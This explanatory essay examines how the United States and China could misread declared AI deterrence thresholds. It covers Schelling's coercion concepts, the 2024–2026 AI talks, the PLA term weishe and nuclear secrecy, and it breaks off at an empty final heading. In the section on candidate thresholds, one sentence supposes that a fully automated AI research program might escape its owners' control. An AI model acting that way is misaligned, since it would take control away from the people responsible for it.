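# How the United States and China could misread each other's AI deterrence thresholds

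## Deterrence signals and declared AI thresholds

Deterrence is the use of threats to prevent a rival from taking an action. States have long practiced it with armies and, since the 1940s, with nuclear weapons. Some strategists now propose extending it to artificial intelligence (AI). A government would announce which AI projects or uses it will not accept from a rival and threaten to respond if the rival went ahead. The proposal concerns the United States and China first because they have the two most advanced AI industries.

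A threat of this sort works only if the other side understands it, and American and Chinese officials have a history of misunderstanding each other. One explanation is that the two countries' strategists think about deterrence differently, use terms that do not match in translation, and disagree about when a state should show its strength and when it should hide it. A competing explanation is that the two governments usually understand each other's words well enough, but want incompatible things and do not believe each other's promises. The difference matters in practice because a better glossary can fix mistranslations but does little to reduce distrust.

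### Threats and assurances

The standard vocabulary comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling's book *Arms and Influence* (1966). *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Carter, 2021) summarizes it for American officials who have to interpret Chinese behavior. In Schelling's scheme, coercion means using threats to make someone comply with one's wishes. It includes deterrence and compellence, which differ in what the threatener wants.

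Deterrence tries to prevent an act that has not yet happened. A farmer who puts up a sign about a dangerous dog is deterring trespassers. American troops near the border between the two Koreas deter a northern invasion because the invaders would run into them at once, and the United States would find it hard to stay out of the war.

Compellence aims to make the target do something, or stop what it is already doing. A parking company uses it when it clamps a car until the driver pays. President Kennedy used it in October 1962, when he put a naval blockade around Cuba and demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles.

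Many acts of coercion both compel and deter. A landlord may threaten to evict a tenant unless he pays the overdue rent now and never misses a month again. China had both aims in its border war with India, also in 1962. India had set up military outposts on land that China claimed, and Beijing ordered it to withdraw them. When negotiations failed, Chinese forces attacked and destroyed the outposts. In Carter's reading, the attack compelled India to leave and deterred it from coming back.

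An assurance is a stated or implied promise that a rival who complies will not face punishment or further demands. China gave India one in 1962 by withdrawing its victorious troops to their pre-crisis positions, signaling that it would accept the earlier situation if India did too. A threat without an assurance is weak because a target that expects to suffer either way has no reason to comply.

Compellence is usually harder than deterrence, because a government that stops or retreats does so in view of others and loses face, while one that refrains from acting can always claim it never meant to act. Carter distinguishes the two by the coercer's intent. The target cannot see that intent, so it has to guess whether the other side wants it to stay where it is or to go back.

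He also lists the conditions for deterrence to work. The threatener must make clear what it wants to prevent and how it will respond. The target must believe that the threatener has the means and the will to act, and must know how to avoid punishment. The punishment must hurt the target more than abstaining would, and the target must not be able to retaliate so severely that the threatener gives up. Clear language helps a target understand the demand and how to comply, but it cannot change how much punishment, abstaining or retaliation would hurt. A government that believes its future depends on leading in AI may understand a threat perfectly and still decide that leading is worth the punishment.

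### The steps of a signal

A signal is a statement or action meant to inform a rival about intentions or capability. It passes through five steps: the sender's intention, its wording, translation, what the receiver can observe, and what the receiver infers. A mismatch between what the sender means and what the receiver understands can arise at any step.

A government may not have decided what it would fight over, and its departments may disagree. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that in November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was playing down his differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over AI chip restrictions, after airing them himself. A foreign analyst who took either man's view as settled policy could have been wrong even if they had understood his words correctly.

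Senders often choose to word their signals vaguely. During a 2012 standoff with the Philippines over Scarborough Shoal, a reef that both countries claim, China restricted imports of Philippine bananas, officially because of pests. A state-owned travel agency suspended tours, citing safety. Carter counts both as pressure over the reef, though Beijing never officially made the link. Such vagueness lets the sender back down quietly, but the receiver may believe the stated reasons and miss the signal.

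Translation can change the scope of a claim. Translators usually render the Chinese word *weishe* (威慑) as "deterrence", although Chinese military texts define it to include compellence. An American reading the translation may therefore expect only a demand not to act when the Chinese author also meant a demand to back down.

A signal also fails if the receiver does not detect it. In May 1962, China feared that Taiwan would invade with American support and moved troops to the Taiwan Strait without announcing it. Carter, following the political scientist Allen Whiting, describes this as a message to American and Taiwanese intelligence services, which Beijing expected to notice the movement. Analysts also sometimes mistake a routine exercise in satellite images for a deliberate warning.

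Both explanations of misreading apply to the last step, inference. The receiver fills gaps in the message using its own habits of thought, so it may misjudge a foreign sender in good faith. It can also understand the warning correctly and still not believe it. From outside, the two failures look alike because the warning goes unheeded in both cases. Historians can sometimes tell them apart by checking what the receiving officials wrote to one another at the time, to see whether they misstated the warning or stated it correctly and dismissed it.

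An error early in the sequence does not necessarily ruin the signal. A government that mistranslates a speech may still draw the right conclusion from troop movements. Such errors are harder to correct with AI, because much of the relevant activity happens inside computers and leaves little for outsiders to photograph.

### What an AI threshold would be

An AI threshold is a point in a rival's AI development or use beyond which a state publicly says it will respond. It differs from a norm, which sets a limit but threatens no response, and from a general warning, which threatens a response without specifying the point that would trigger it. There is no agreed list of such thresholds, but three candidates show the range.

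A state could set its threshold at a training run of a given size. Developers train a large AI model by running calculations on thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, so the threshold could be a number of calculations that no rival's training run may exceed. The European Union's AI Act already uses a figure of this kind, 10<sup>25</sup> operations, to help identify the models that carry extra legal duties. A number is less likely than almost any phrase to change meaning in translation. But compliance would be hard to observe, because satellites can show a data center's buildings and power supply but not what its chips are computing. The number would also become outdated as better methods let developers get the same abilities from fewer calculations.

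Another candidate threshold is fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train their successors without human researchers. A rival might fear that such a program would pull ahead too fast for anyone to catch up, or would escape its owners' control. But laboratories hand over research tasks gradually, so two governments could disagree in good faith about whether a program that still employed a few human supervisors had crossed the threshold.

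The threshold could also be the use of AI in an attack, such as a cyberattack on a power grid that an AI system planned and carried out. This is closest to the deterrence that soldiers and diplomats already know, because the harm is visible. The victim would still have to establish who was responsible and whether AI had made a difference. The threat is also triggered only after the damage is done, so it is useless to a government that fears a rival merely having a powerful system.

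The same limit on AI development can be deterrence or compellence, depending on whether the rival has already started the work. Suppose a state warns a rival not to train a model above a certain size. If the rival has not started, it only has to refrain, but if it is secretly halfway through, it has to stop and abandon the work already done. The government issuing the warning may not know which it is demanding.

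A state might declare an AI threshold because a rival cannot respect a limit it doesn't know about. A public declaration also puts the state's reputation at stake, which gives the threat some credibility. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal that states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, depends on threats that the rival understands and believes. Carter makes a strong argument against public threats, writing that they often fail because the target would lose face by complying, so a coercer often does better to keep its threats quiet or to avoid tying them to specific demands. A declared AI threshold is public and specific by definition. Declaring one lowers the risk that the rival crosses it by accident, but makes it harder for the rival to back down without losing face.

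### Contacts and declared limits up to December 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In Lima that November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) reports that both sides said they would pursue cooperation on AI after their leaders met in Busan in 2025. The two governments agreed on a new dialogue during President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 and held its first session in September, within their existing trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. At the Washington summit that month,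 they agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while Chinese officials still use the term AI. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next session was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, but it is unconfirmed whether it took place that day.

None of the statements reported from the 2026 meetings contains an AI threshold backed by a threat. In September the White House announced talks on "risks and benefits" and the incident channel. It left unclear which incidents would count, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Bessent, who leads the talks for Washington, said on 10 November that they should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two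 sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi called in October for joint work on rules and standards and for AI that stays under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Neither man said at what point the other country's AI work would bring a response.

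The closest thing to a declared limit came from the talks in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times quoted him referring first to "any military decisions" and later to "no major military operation", a much narrower promise. According to VOA, the US-funded broadcaster, no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement. In the Chinese account, carried by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from Centrum.cz, notes that this account sets no specific limits on military systems. It also raises the question of whether a commander could approve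 a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. Neither government has publicly answered that question or explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Even with those details filled in, the Shenzhen understanding would not be an AI threshold, because it calls for both countries to restrain themselves and attaches no penalty. The same is true of the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. Sun, a Chinese scholar at Tsinghua University, calls the Lima statement "a clear red line", but each government set that limit on its own conduct.

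Washington has applied pressure without stating a threshold. Bessent accused China of having "dangerous" AI models that attackers were already using in cyberattacks. He recommended an American technological lead as the defense, and The Straits Times reported no threat of retaliation. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organizations rent in data centers abroad. Such measures penalize China now, but as reported, they include no threshold in Chinese AI development that triggered them and no assurance that any Chinese step would end them.

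In a May interview reproduced by Geopolitechs, Trump said shared AI guardrails were hard to propose while the United States and China were competing. In September he was again reluctant to add guardrails, because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A government that wants to stay ahead has reason not to name a limit that its rival could then apply to it.

The summit statements are a small part of what the two governments say about AI, and they would not include private warnings. Carter finds that Beijing has tended to prefer unpublicized deployments to open threats, partly because both sides can then step back without embarrassment. Either government could similarly warn the other about an AI project in private. Such a warning would not be a declared threshold, and the rival would have to recognize it without a public text to check it against.

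## What the Chinese term weishe covers

The Chinese term weishe is usually translated as "deterrence". A 2002 supplement to the military encyclopedia of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) describes a strategy of weishe as displaying military power, or threatening to use it, to compel an opponent to submit. An opponent could submit by calling off a planned attack or by giving up territory it already held. In a teaching text from the same year, PLA writers added that attackers as well as defenders can use weishe, by convincing the defender that the losses from resisting would be too great.

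The definition barely changed over the next decade. The American analyst Dean Cheng reports in the Heritage Foundation's *Evolving Chinese Thinking About Deterrence* that a 2011 PLA volume of military terms again describes weishe as ending with the opponent's submission, and that it includes both offensive and defensive strategies. Cheng interprets the offensive strategies as coercive and the defensive ones as dissuasive.

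The two functions are clearest in *Science of Military Strategy*, a title that both the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences and its National Defense University have used for their textbooks. The academy's 2005 edition says that weishe dissuades an opponent from doing something or persuades it of what it ought to do. The university's 2020 edition says more bluntly that weishe either stops the opponent from acting or coerces it into doing what it must. In both cases, the opponent submits to the will of the side making the threat, which makes weishe nearly equivalent to Schelling's "coercion".

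The 2020 chapter also defines strategic weishe, meaning weishe at the level of national policy, as a form of military struggle. A state displays its strength and its resolve to use it. The opponent sees that it stands to lose more than it could gain, or more than it could bear, and so retreats, compromises or yields. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, publishes an English translation beside the Chinese, but the translation mistakenly has "the country and the army" conceding instead of the opponent. Later in the chapter, it renders the Chinese principle of striking only after the enemy has struck (*houfa zhiren*, 后发制人) as "pre-emptive measures", which means the opposite. These errors could lead American readers to misjudge Chinese doctrine badly, even if the word weishe itself gave them no trouble.

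Not all Chinese authors use weishe as the textbook does. *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (Kaufman and Waidelich, 2023) covers about four dozen Chinese military and civilian texts, most of them from 2017 to 2022. Some authors use weishe exactly as an American would use "deterrence". Zhang Wenzong, of a Chinese institute for international relations, defines it as using force "to scare the adversary away from doing something". Many others use it in the broad sense. Kaufman and Waidelich chose their texts to show the range of opinion, so their study does not show which usage is more common among Chinese officials. Because usage varies, a reader has to work out the meaning from the sentence each time.

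### The characters and related words

The character *wei* (威) means power that inspires awe, and *she* (慑) means to frighten or cow someone. The English "deter" comes from the Latin *deterrere*, to frighten away. Weishe has no equivalent of "away", so it leaves open what the frightened party should do next. Li Bin, a nuclear expert at Tsinghua University in Beijing, defined weishe in a 2014 article as "the use of force to make the other party perceive fear". Kaufman and Waidelich report that he concluded "coercion" may be the better translation.

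A commentary in the UK government's *Issues in Sino-US Nuclear Relations* reaches the same conclusion for a different reason. It connects weishe with "winning without fighting", an old ideal of Chinese strategy. An enemy can lose without fighting either by holding back or by giving the other side what it wants. However, Chinese writers customarily use weishe to mean "deterrence" and have a separate expression, *heweiya* (核威压), for nuclear coercion.

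Chinese writers can distinguish between preventing an action and forcing one when they want to. *Shezhi* (慑止) combines "frighten" and "stop", and PLA authors use it for preventing an attack. *Shefu* (慑服) combines "frighten" and "submit", and it appears in the PLA's name for strikes in space that aim to make an enemy give in. In the 2020 sentence on the two functions of weishe, the National Defense University describes one as *ezhi* (遏止), to check or stop, and the other as *xiepo* (胁迫), to coerce. The university saw a difference between the two kinds of threat but chose to call both weishe.

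### How the PLA expects weishe to work

The PLA National Defense University sets three requirements for weishe. A state needs strength, without which a threat is only a bluff. This strength is mainly military, but population, economy, technology and diplomatic influence add to it. The state also needs the determination to use its strength, and it must convey both so that the opponent understands them correctly. The university adds that both sides must think along similar lines, for example by wanting to limit their losses, because a leader who will fight to the death is hard to frighten.

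American strategists would find all of this familiar. Carter's conditions for successful deterrence also include means, will and clear communication, and Kaufman and Waidelich write that Chinese authors often credit these three requirements to Henry Kissinger.

The university then divides weishe into five domains:

- Nuclear weishe rests on the threat of nuclear use or nuclear retaliation. The university describes three levels of it: an arsenal large enough to disarm the enemy in one massive strike, a small arsenal that threatens cities, and a middle level that is "sufficient and effective".
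- Conventional weishe uses non-nuclear forces. The university considers it more believable than the nuclear kind because leaders can control the damage.
- Space weishe threatens the satellites on which modern armies depend for communication, navigation and missile warning.
- Information weishe relies on cyberattacks and electronic attacks, whose origin can be hard to establish.
- People's war weishe confronts an invader with the prospect of fighting a mobilized population.

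*Understanding Weishe* (Rice, 2025) treats a credible nuclear force as close to a prerequisite for the other types, because it lowers the risk that pressure by other means will end in nuclear war. The paper also notes that the university expects new types to emerge as technology develops. Rice, who teaches Chinese military strategy at the US Marine Corps War College, mentions artificial intelligence and drones among the fields where Chinese capabilities are growing.

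Weishe continues through peace, crisis and war. In peacetime it is meant to delay or prevent war and keep conditions favorable for China's development. In a crisis it is meant to stop the opponent from making matters worse and to put Chinese forces in a good position for the first battle if war comes. The university thinks weishe works best while the opponent is still weighing its options, which fits Schelling's idea of deterrence. In wartime, however, weishe includes "surgical" strikes, small attacks meant to make the enemy give up a larger fight. PLA writers describe such activity as quasi-war, an area between ordinary military activity and open war.

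### From an atmosphere of war to warning strikes

The PLA National Defense University lists eight ways of carrying out weishe. The examples below are the university's, and the last column gives the description an English-speaking reader would probably use.

| Method | Examples | Likely description in English |
|---|---|---|
| Creating an atmosphere of war | Leaders declare that they will fight; the legislature orders mobilization; front-line civilians evacuate | Deterrence, then preparation for war |
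| Displaying advanced weapons | Parades, weapons tests, live firing | Deterrence |
| Holding military exercises | Large or small drills, alone or with foreign forces | Deterrence |
| Adjusting deployments | Massing troops, sending supplies forward, moving nuclear weapons | Deterrence or compellence, depending on the demand |
| Raising combat readiness | A public announcement, more patrols, local mobilization | Deterrence or compellence, depending on the demand |
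| Attacking information systems | Jamming satellites and radars, replacing television programs, attacking computer networks | Electronic attack or cyberattack |
| Restricting the opponent's movement | Closing sea areas and airspace, close patrols, threatening shipping routes | Coercion |
| Carrying out warning strikes | A few missiles at an isolated military or political target | Limited use of force |

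According to the university, commanders can use one method alone or combine several to reach the intensity they want, and they need not follow a set order. Rice arranged the methods by intensity, with support from more specialized PLA texts. One of these divides air force weishe into low-intensity displays, medium-intensity pressure and high-intensity small strikes, and recommends trying the lower levels first. A textbook on space operations also recommends gradual escalation. Rice acknowledges that creating an atmosphere of war fits the scale badly, because it begins with a speech and can end with a country on a war footing.

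Rice suggests that the English translation of weishe should depend on the intensity of the activity. He would call the air force's low-intensity displays, such as air shows and routine exercises, "deterrence." For medium-intensity activities, which include surveillance flights, patrols and moving units to their wartime positions, he finds "compellence" or "coercion" more accurate. His example is the repeated, large-scale flights by Chinese aircraft into Taiwan's air defense identification zone, the airspace in which Taiwan asks foreign aircraft to identify themselves.

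This is a reasonable guide to how the activities feel to the target, but deterrence and compellence differ in what they demand, not in their intensity. Those flights are deterrence if Beijing wants Taiwan to refrain from declaring independence, and compellence if it wants Taiwan to accept unification. Even a parade can compel if it backs up an ultimatum to withdraw, and even a warning strike can deter if it aims only to prevent the next attack.

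English speakers still draw a line at violence, and on the PLA's list they would probably draw it at attacks on information systems. That is where China goes from showing what it could do to interfering with the opponent's equipment or movements, or hitting its territory. Most Americans would then say that deterrence had failed or that China had moved on to something else. Rice suggests that the Volt Typhoon hacking campaign's intrusions into critical American infrastructure could count as information weishe of fairly low intensity. He says much the same in the space domain about China's 2007 anti-satellite weapon test.

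The warning strike carries the greatest risk of misunderstanding. The university recommends targets whose destruction would shock the opponent without hurting civilians, and it tells commanders to strictly limit the strike's scale so that it does not grow into a war. A Chinese commander could regard such a strike as the last step short of war, but the country whose base was destroyed could reasonably conclude that war had begun.

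These texts show what PLA officers learn, not what the leadership would order in a crisis. Rice had only English translations of some sources, and in those he replaced "deterrence" with weishe, assuming that was the original term. The assumption is probably correct, but his finding that PLA writers use the term consistently over almost twenty years partly depends on it.

### Leaving the opponent room to concede

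Weishe ends in the opponent's submission, but PLA writers also plan to give the opponent a way out, pairing threats with rewards much as Schelling recommended. According to the PLA National Defense University, whoever conveys a threat should show how much China will tolerate, draw a bottom line that the opponent must not cross, and state what the opponent will get if it corrects its "wrong position and behavior".

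The space operations textbook that Rice quotes is more direct and advises moderate pressure, with the aim of "leaving the adversary leeway to come to terms and make concessions". An opponent with no way to back down might escalate. If the pressure proves too strong, commanders should reduce it step by step.

In the 2020 chapter, the university also wants to keep "appropriate" strategic room for maneuver, but the Chinese wording makes clear that this is China's own room for dealing with surprises. Someone searching the chapter for signs of restraint could easily mistake this for a second instance of the same advice.

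The space textbook describes leaving the opponent room to concede and, at the upper end of the scale, forcing an enemy to sign a treaty under weishe. The 2020 formula assumes that the opponent has already taken a wrong position and must change it. That fits compellence better than deterrence, where the target complies by carrying on as before. The formula is also an incomplete assurance, because it offers a reward for changing course but no promise that further demands will not follow.

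### Li Bin's case that the two threats cannot be separated

Li (2015) argues in *Chinese Thinking On Nuclear Weapons* that Chinese strategists use weishe for both deterrence and compellence because they do not believe the two are separate in the conflicts that worry them most. On this account, changing the translation to "coercion" would not correct a mistake.

Li starts from a test he attributes to American strategists, under which a threat is compellence if it aims to change the status quo and deterrence if it does not. He accepts that the test works in a large conflict that stands alone. For example, a country is deterring if it keeps nuclear weapons to prevent a nuclear attack on itself, but not if it uses them to help it occupy a large part of a neighbor's territory.

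But many international conflicts are small, or start small and grow. In a clash over a few outposts, each side can say that the other moved first. Applying the status quo test to the 1962 border war would have required first deciding whose land the Indian outposts stood on, which was what India and China were fighting over.

Li then gives a nuclear example, in which a country attacks a neighbor with conventional forces and relies on its nuclear arsenal to discourage a counterattack. Viewed alone, the second step looks like deterrence, because the country is preventing an attack on itself, but in the whole sequence nuclear weapons are helping an aggressor keep its gains. Li traces the Chinese view to a holistic philosophy that judges an act by the whole situation. He repeated the argument when discussing a multilingual glossary of nuclear terms that China had helped compile, according to The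 Diplomat's *US-China Strategic Nuclear Terminology* (2016). The glossary defined technical terms precisely but left out several general ones that he thought mattered more, including deterrence and compellence.

Li is right that "deterrence" is a flattering label, which either side in a murky conflict can claim by starting its account at a convenient moment. But this does not make the two kinds of threat impossible to tell apart. Schelling's distinction depends on what the target has to do, and the target often knows this even when nobody agrees on who started the quarrel. In Li's own example, the neighbor understands that it must not counterattack but disputes whether the demand is fair.

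Holism also seems unlikely to explain much here. Western strategists, without drawing on Chinese philosophy, have long worried that a secure nuclear arsenal might free its owner to start smaller wars, which they call the stability–instability paradox. National habits of thought may make Chinese experts quicker to raise this concern, but Western experts can easily understand it.

### Why American deterrence looked offensive from Beijing

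Li's argument explains why Chinese negotiators kept criticizing nuclear deterrence as offensive. The criticism puzzled their American counterparts, who thought of deterrence as defensive because its purpose was to prevent attacks.

The complaint was aimed at the US policy of keeping open the option of using nuclear weapons first, including in response to a conventional attack. Li argues that such a policy could encourage a country to commit conventional aggression, because it could use the nuclear threat to deter a response. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first. If every nuclear power kept them only for retaliation against nuclear attack, he writes, there would be much less scope for compellence. China therefore officially condemns "nuclear deterrence based on first use of nuclear weapons" but not retaliation.

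American policy looks different to a government that has promised to defend its allies, because the threat of first use is meant to stop an enemy from overrunning them. Both descriptions of the policy can be true, and which one a government finds convincing depends largely on whose aggression it fears. Li and Zhao (2016) argue in *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* that the differences come partly from unequal strength and different surroundings, but also from nuclear philosophies that each country developed over many years of making policy, so the disagreement can't be reduced to self-interest.

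More recent Chinese writing suggests that Chinese authors understand what Americans mean by deterrence and still object to US nuclear weapons and plans. They distinguish "pure" from "warfighting" weishe, concepts borrowed from Western debates. A state practicing pure weishe keeps nuclear weapons so that nobody will use them, while one practicing warfighting weishe prepares to use them in a limited way against military targets. In the texts that Kaufman and Waidelich examined, nearly all the Chinese authors who raised the subject put the United States in the warfighting category. In 2019, for example, four researchers at the PLA Rocket Force's engineering university cited American work on smaller nuclear bombs as evidence that Washington was lowering the threshold for using them.

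Beijing has adopted the disputed term for its own forces. The Academy of Military Sciences, in the 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, called nuclear weishe the main form of military struggle in the nuclear domain, according to the Jamestown Foundation. The PLA National Defense University wrote in 2020 that weishe is "not a patent of hegemonism" and claimed that China's version differs fundamentally from the American one. It said the United States uses deterrence pre-emptively to seek hegemony and treats it as a strategy in its own right. China, it said, uses weishe to curb aggression, as one means within a defensive strategy, and only when others force it to.

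These claims are about motive, and a textbook for Chinese officers is not a neutral source on that. They also fit poorly with the rest of the chapter, in which the university reserves China's right to use military means at any time if someone violates its territory, challenges its national unity or threatens its development interests. Those conditions give China wide latitude to decide that others have forced it to act. In other Chinese texts, Kaufman and Waidelich found an idea that connects these positions, which is that weishe can mean changing the present situation into what Beijing regards as the legitimate status quo. By that definition, a campaign to make Taiwan accept unification is defensive, though people in Taiwan could reasonably disagree.

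In The Star's *As US rivalry intensifies, Chinese strategists call for new approach* (2024), Jiang Tianjiao, a Chinese scholar who has written on American nuclear strategy, says that as unofficial talks between the two countries deepened after 2000, the participants gradually realized they did not agree on what "deterrence" meant. When Americans used the word, some Chinese scholars heard disrespect, "or even humiliation and bullying". He also notes that American leaders kept extending the concept, with "tailored deterrence" for particular adversaries and further versions for cyberspace and outer space.

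Jiang describes the term's tone as much as its definition. An American who tells a Chinese audience that Washington intends to "deter China" may think he has described a precaution, while his listeners may hear a plan to frighten China into obedience. This misunderstanding can do harm even when everyone knows which act the threat covers. Specialists who were trying to understand one another needed years of regular meetings to discover it.

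### How much of the difference survives

Cheng emphasizes the gap between the two concepts the most. Besides the broader definition, he points to a difference in what counts as success. In the Heritage Foundation study, he argues that Americans tend to treat deterrence as a goal, speaking for instance of deterring an adversary from acting in space. In his account, Chinese strategists treat weishe as a means to a political goal, so stopping a particular act matters only so far as it serves that goal. The National Defense University's comparison supports him on this point, as it also describes Chinese weishe as a means.

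Rice draws on the same PLA texts but sees less of a contrast. He finds the foundations of weishe "not so dissimilar" to those of classic Western theory, because both rest on capability, will, communication and the opponent's calculation of costs. He expects the differences to appear in practice. His example is Mao Zedong's boast that the American atomic bomb could not scare the Chinese people, who would defeat an invasion with "millet and rifles". The US State Department took this as an expression of revolutionary faith. In 2002, a PLA researcher counted it among the first successes of weishe, because it warned that an invader would have to fight the whole population. However, Rice cites no evidence that the boast changed an American decision.

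Weishe also looks less unusual when compared with the English word "coercion" than with "deterrence." Kaufman and Waidelich go further and trace much of the Chinese debate to American Cold War theorists. They acknowledge that Chinese authors find the concept fuzzy, but add that many Western authors do too.

American officials use "deterrence" more loosely than American theorists do, and their usage can include killing people. In January 2020 the United States killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani with a drone strike in Baghdad, and the Pentagon said the purpose was to deter future Iranian attacks. That comes close to the PLA's warning strike in both method and stated purpose.

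Official definitions still differ. In 2004 the Pentagon defined strategic deterrence as preventing "adversary aggression or coercion" that threatens vital American interests or national survival. Kaufman and Waidelich consider this similar to a definition that researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences gave in 2019, but the resemblance is loose. The Chinese researchers measured strategic weishe by how well the PLA can deter anything that impedes China from achieving its strategic objectives. Since an objective is something a state does not have yet, weishe in this sense can also help China make new gains, whereas deterrence in the Pentagon's definition protects what the United States already has.

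Like their American counterparts, Chinese strategists weigh costs, worry about credibility, and distinguish stopping an act from forcing one, with separate verbs for the two. Their reasoning about threats is therefore not wholly different, but PLA doctrine differs in narrower ways. It uses the single noun weishe for both kinds of threat, extends that noun to limited attacks, and defines defense according to Beijing's view of the rightful status quo.

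## Disclosure and concealment as sources of strength

Under PLA doctrine, commanders should display China's strength, but China has never published how many nuclear warheads it has. These practices can be compatible because a government can discourage an attack both by showing its weapons and by hiding them.

Showing a weapon makes a threat believable. A rival that has watched a missile fly knows that its owner can build one that works. Openness can also reassure a rival. If a government promises to stop at 100 missiles and lets foreign inspectors count them, the rival can check the promise and has less reason to build more missiles of its own. But the rival also learns what it would have to defend against or destroy.

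Hiding weapons protects them. This matters most to a country with a small force, because a rival might hope to destroy the whole force in a surprise first strike before it can be used.

### Why an attacker needs to know the total

Suppose a country has a small number of missiles and a rival is considering a first strike. Any missile that survives could destroy a city, so the rival has to find every one. The rival's satellites and spies have located 20.

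Suppose a rival has located 20 of a country's missiles. If the country has announced that it owns exactly 20, and the rival believes it, the rival knows it has found them all. If the country has announced 24, the rival knows that at least four would survive an attack and that it has to keep looking. If the total is secret, the rival cannot tell whether there are more to find. A published total therefore helps an attacker even if it reveals no locations, because the attacker can use it to decide when to stop searching.

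Good intelligence does not easily remove doubt about how many missiles are hidden. Suppose a rival thinks a country is equally likely to have 20 or 24 missiles, and has a 90 percent chance of finding each one. It would find exactly 20 about 12 percent of the time if there were 20, and about 13 percent of the time if there were 24. So after finding 20, it would still face roughly even odds that four more are hidden.

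Extra warheads help an attacker destroy missiles in known locations, but no number of them will reliably destroy a missile whose location the attacker does not know. If each warhead has a 95 percent chance of destroying its target and failures are independent, firing one at each of 20 located missiles has only a 36 percent chance of destroying them all. Firing two at each raises that chance to 95 percent.

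A large force needs this protection less. A strike that destroys 95 percent of 1,000 missiles leaves 50, enough to devastate the attacker, so the owner can publish the total at little risk. The same success rate against 20 missiles leaves one, which the attacker might hope to shoot down in flight.

A country with a small force could promise to have no more than, for example, 100 missiles, instead of announcing its exact total. This would limit the rival's fears, but the rival still would not know when it had found every missile. However, the rival would want proof, and inspections thorough enough to provide proof could also reveal where the missiles are.

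### What China shows and what it withholds

According to Li, Chinese experts have traditionally argued that transparency about intentions matters more than transparency about capabilities, and that a small nuclear force needs more secrecy to protect it.

China makes some of its intentions public, including its promise never to use nuclear weapons first and its pledge not to engage in an arms race. According to Li, Americans usually use "arms race" for two countries that arm because each fears the other, while Chinese speakers mean a contest for world domination. China is therefore promising not to build a huge arsenal in pursuit of hegemony, but it keeps the option of adding missiles if American missile defenses threaten its ability to retaliate. An American who takes the pledge as a limit on the size of China's arsenal will see any such increase as a broken promise.

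PLA doctrine does not specify a number of warheads either. *Chinese Views of the Changing Nuclear Balance* (Radzinsky, 2021) found that Chinese military texts set a qualitative standard, a "small but streamlined" force that can survive an attack and get through the enemy's defenses. Radzinsky concludes that an arsenal well below, equal to or above the American one could meet this standard. A foreign analyst could therefore believe everything China says about its intentions and still not know how many warheads to expect.

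Alongside this secrecy, China displays its weapons more than it used to, in keeping with the PLA's demand that the opponent see the strength behind weishe. Li reported in 2015 that China was showing more military systems at parades and tolerating more leaks on social media, although it had no system for regularly publishing nuclear information. In September 2024 the PLA test-fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific for the first time in more than four decades. A year later it paraded land-, sea- and air-launched nuclear missiles through Beijing.

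These displays showed what kinds of weapons China has, but not how many it has or where it keeps them. This meets the need to display weapons while leaving an attacker unsure that it has found them all.

### American openness and its exceptions

American analysts tend to trust capabilities more than promises, because a government can change its mind overnight but needs years to build missiles. Mahnken and Evans (2019), in *Ambiguity, Risk, and Limited Great Power Conflict*, recall that when the Soviet Union pledged in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, American policymakers dismissed the pledge as insincere. Soviet war plans that came to light later included early, large-scale nuclear use. After that experience, an American official is unlikely to accept China's similar pledge as a substitute for a count of its weapons.

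Washington and Moscow also spent decades negotiating limits on their long-range nuclear forces and checking each other's compliance. That gave American officials a standard of openness that China, which has never accepted a treaty limit on the size of its arsenal, does not meet.

The United States also keeps many secrets. It has published the size of its warhead stockpile in some years and withheld it in others. Its official policy leaves open whether it would fight to defend Taiwan, so that Beijing has to plan for possible American intervention but Taipei cannot count on it. The US Air Force flew the F-117 stealth attack aircraft for seven years before the Pentagon acknowledged it in 1988. Governments have an especially strong reason to keep cyber weapons secret, because demonstrating one can reveal the software flaw it exploits and allow the target to fix it.

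The United States and China keep different nuclear secrets. Washington has been fairly open about how many warheads it has but deliberately vague about when it would use them, including whether it would use them first. Beijing says it will never use nuclear weapons first but doesn't say how many it has. Each country is open about what does it the least harm to reveal. The United States loses little if a rival counts its large force, but a promise not to strike first would worry allies who rely on its nuclear protection. China has no such allies to reassure, and its force has been small enough that keeping its size secret matters.

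This suggests that strength and circumstances explain more of the disagreement than national attitudes to secrecy do. If so, China should find numbers easier to publish as its arsenal grows. It has not done so yet, but better American missile defenses and precision weapons could still give it a military reason for secrecy. Secrecy can also give a state bargaining power. Mahnken and Evans point out that North Korea and Iran both won concessions from governments that wanted to see into their nuclear programs and limit them.

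### Worst-case estimates and suspicious requests

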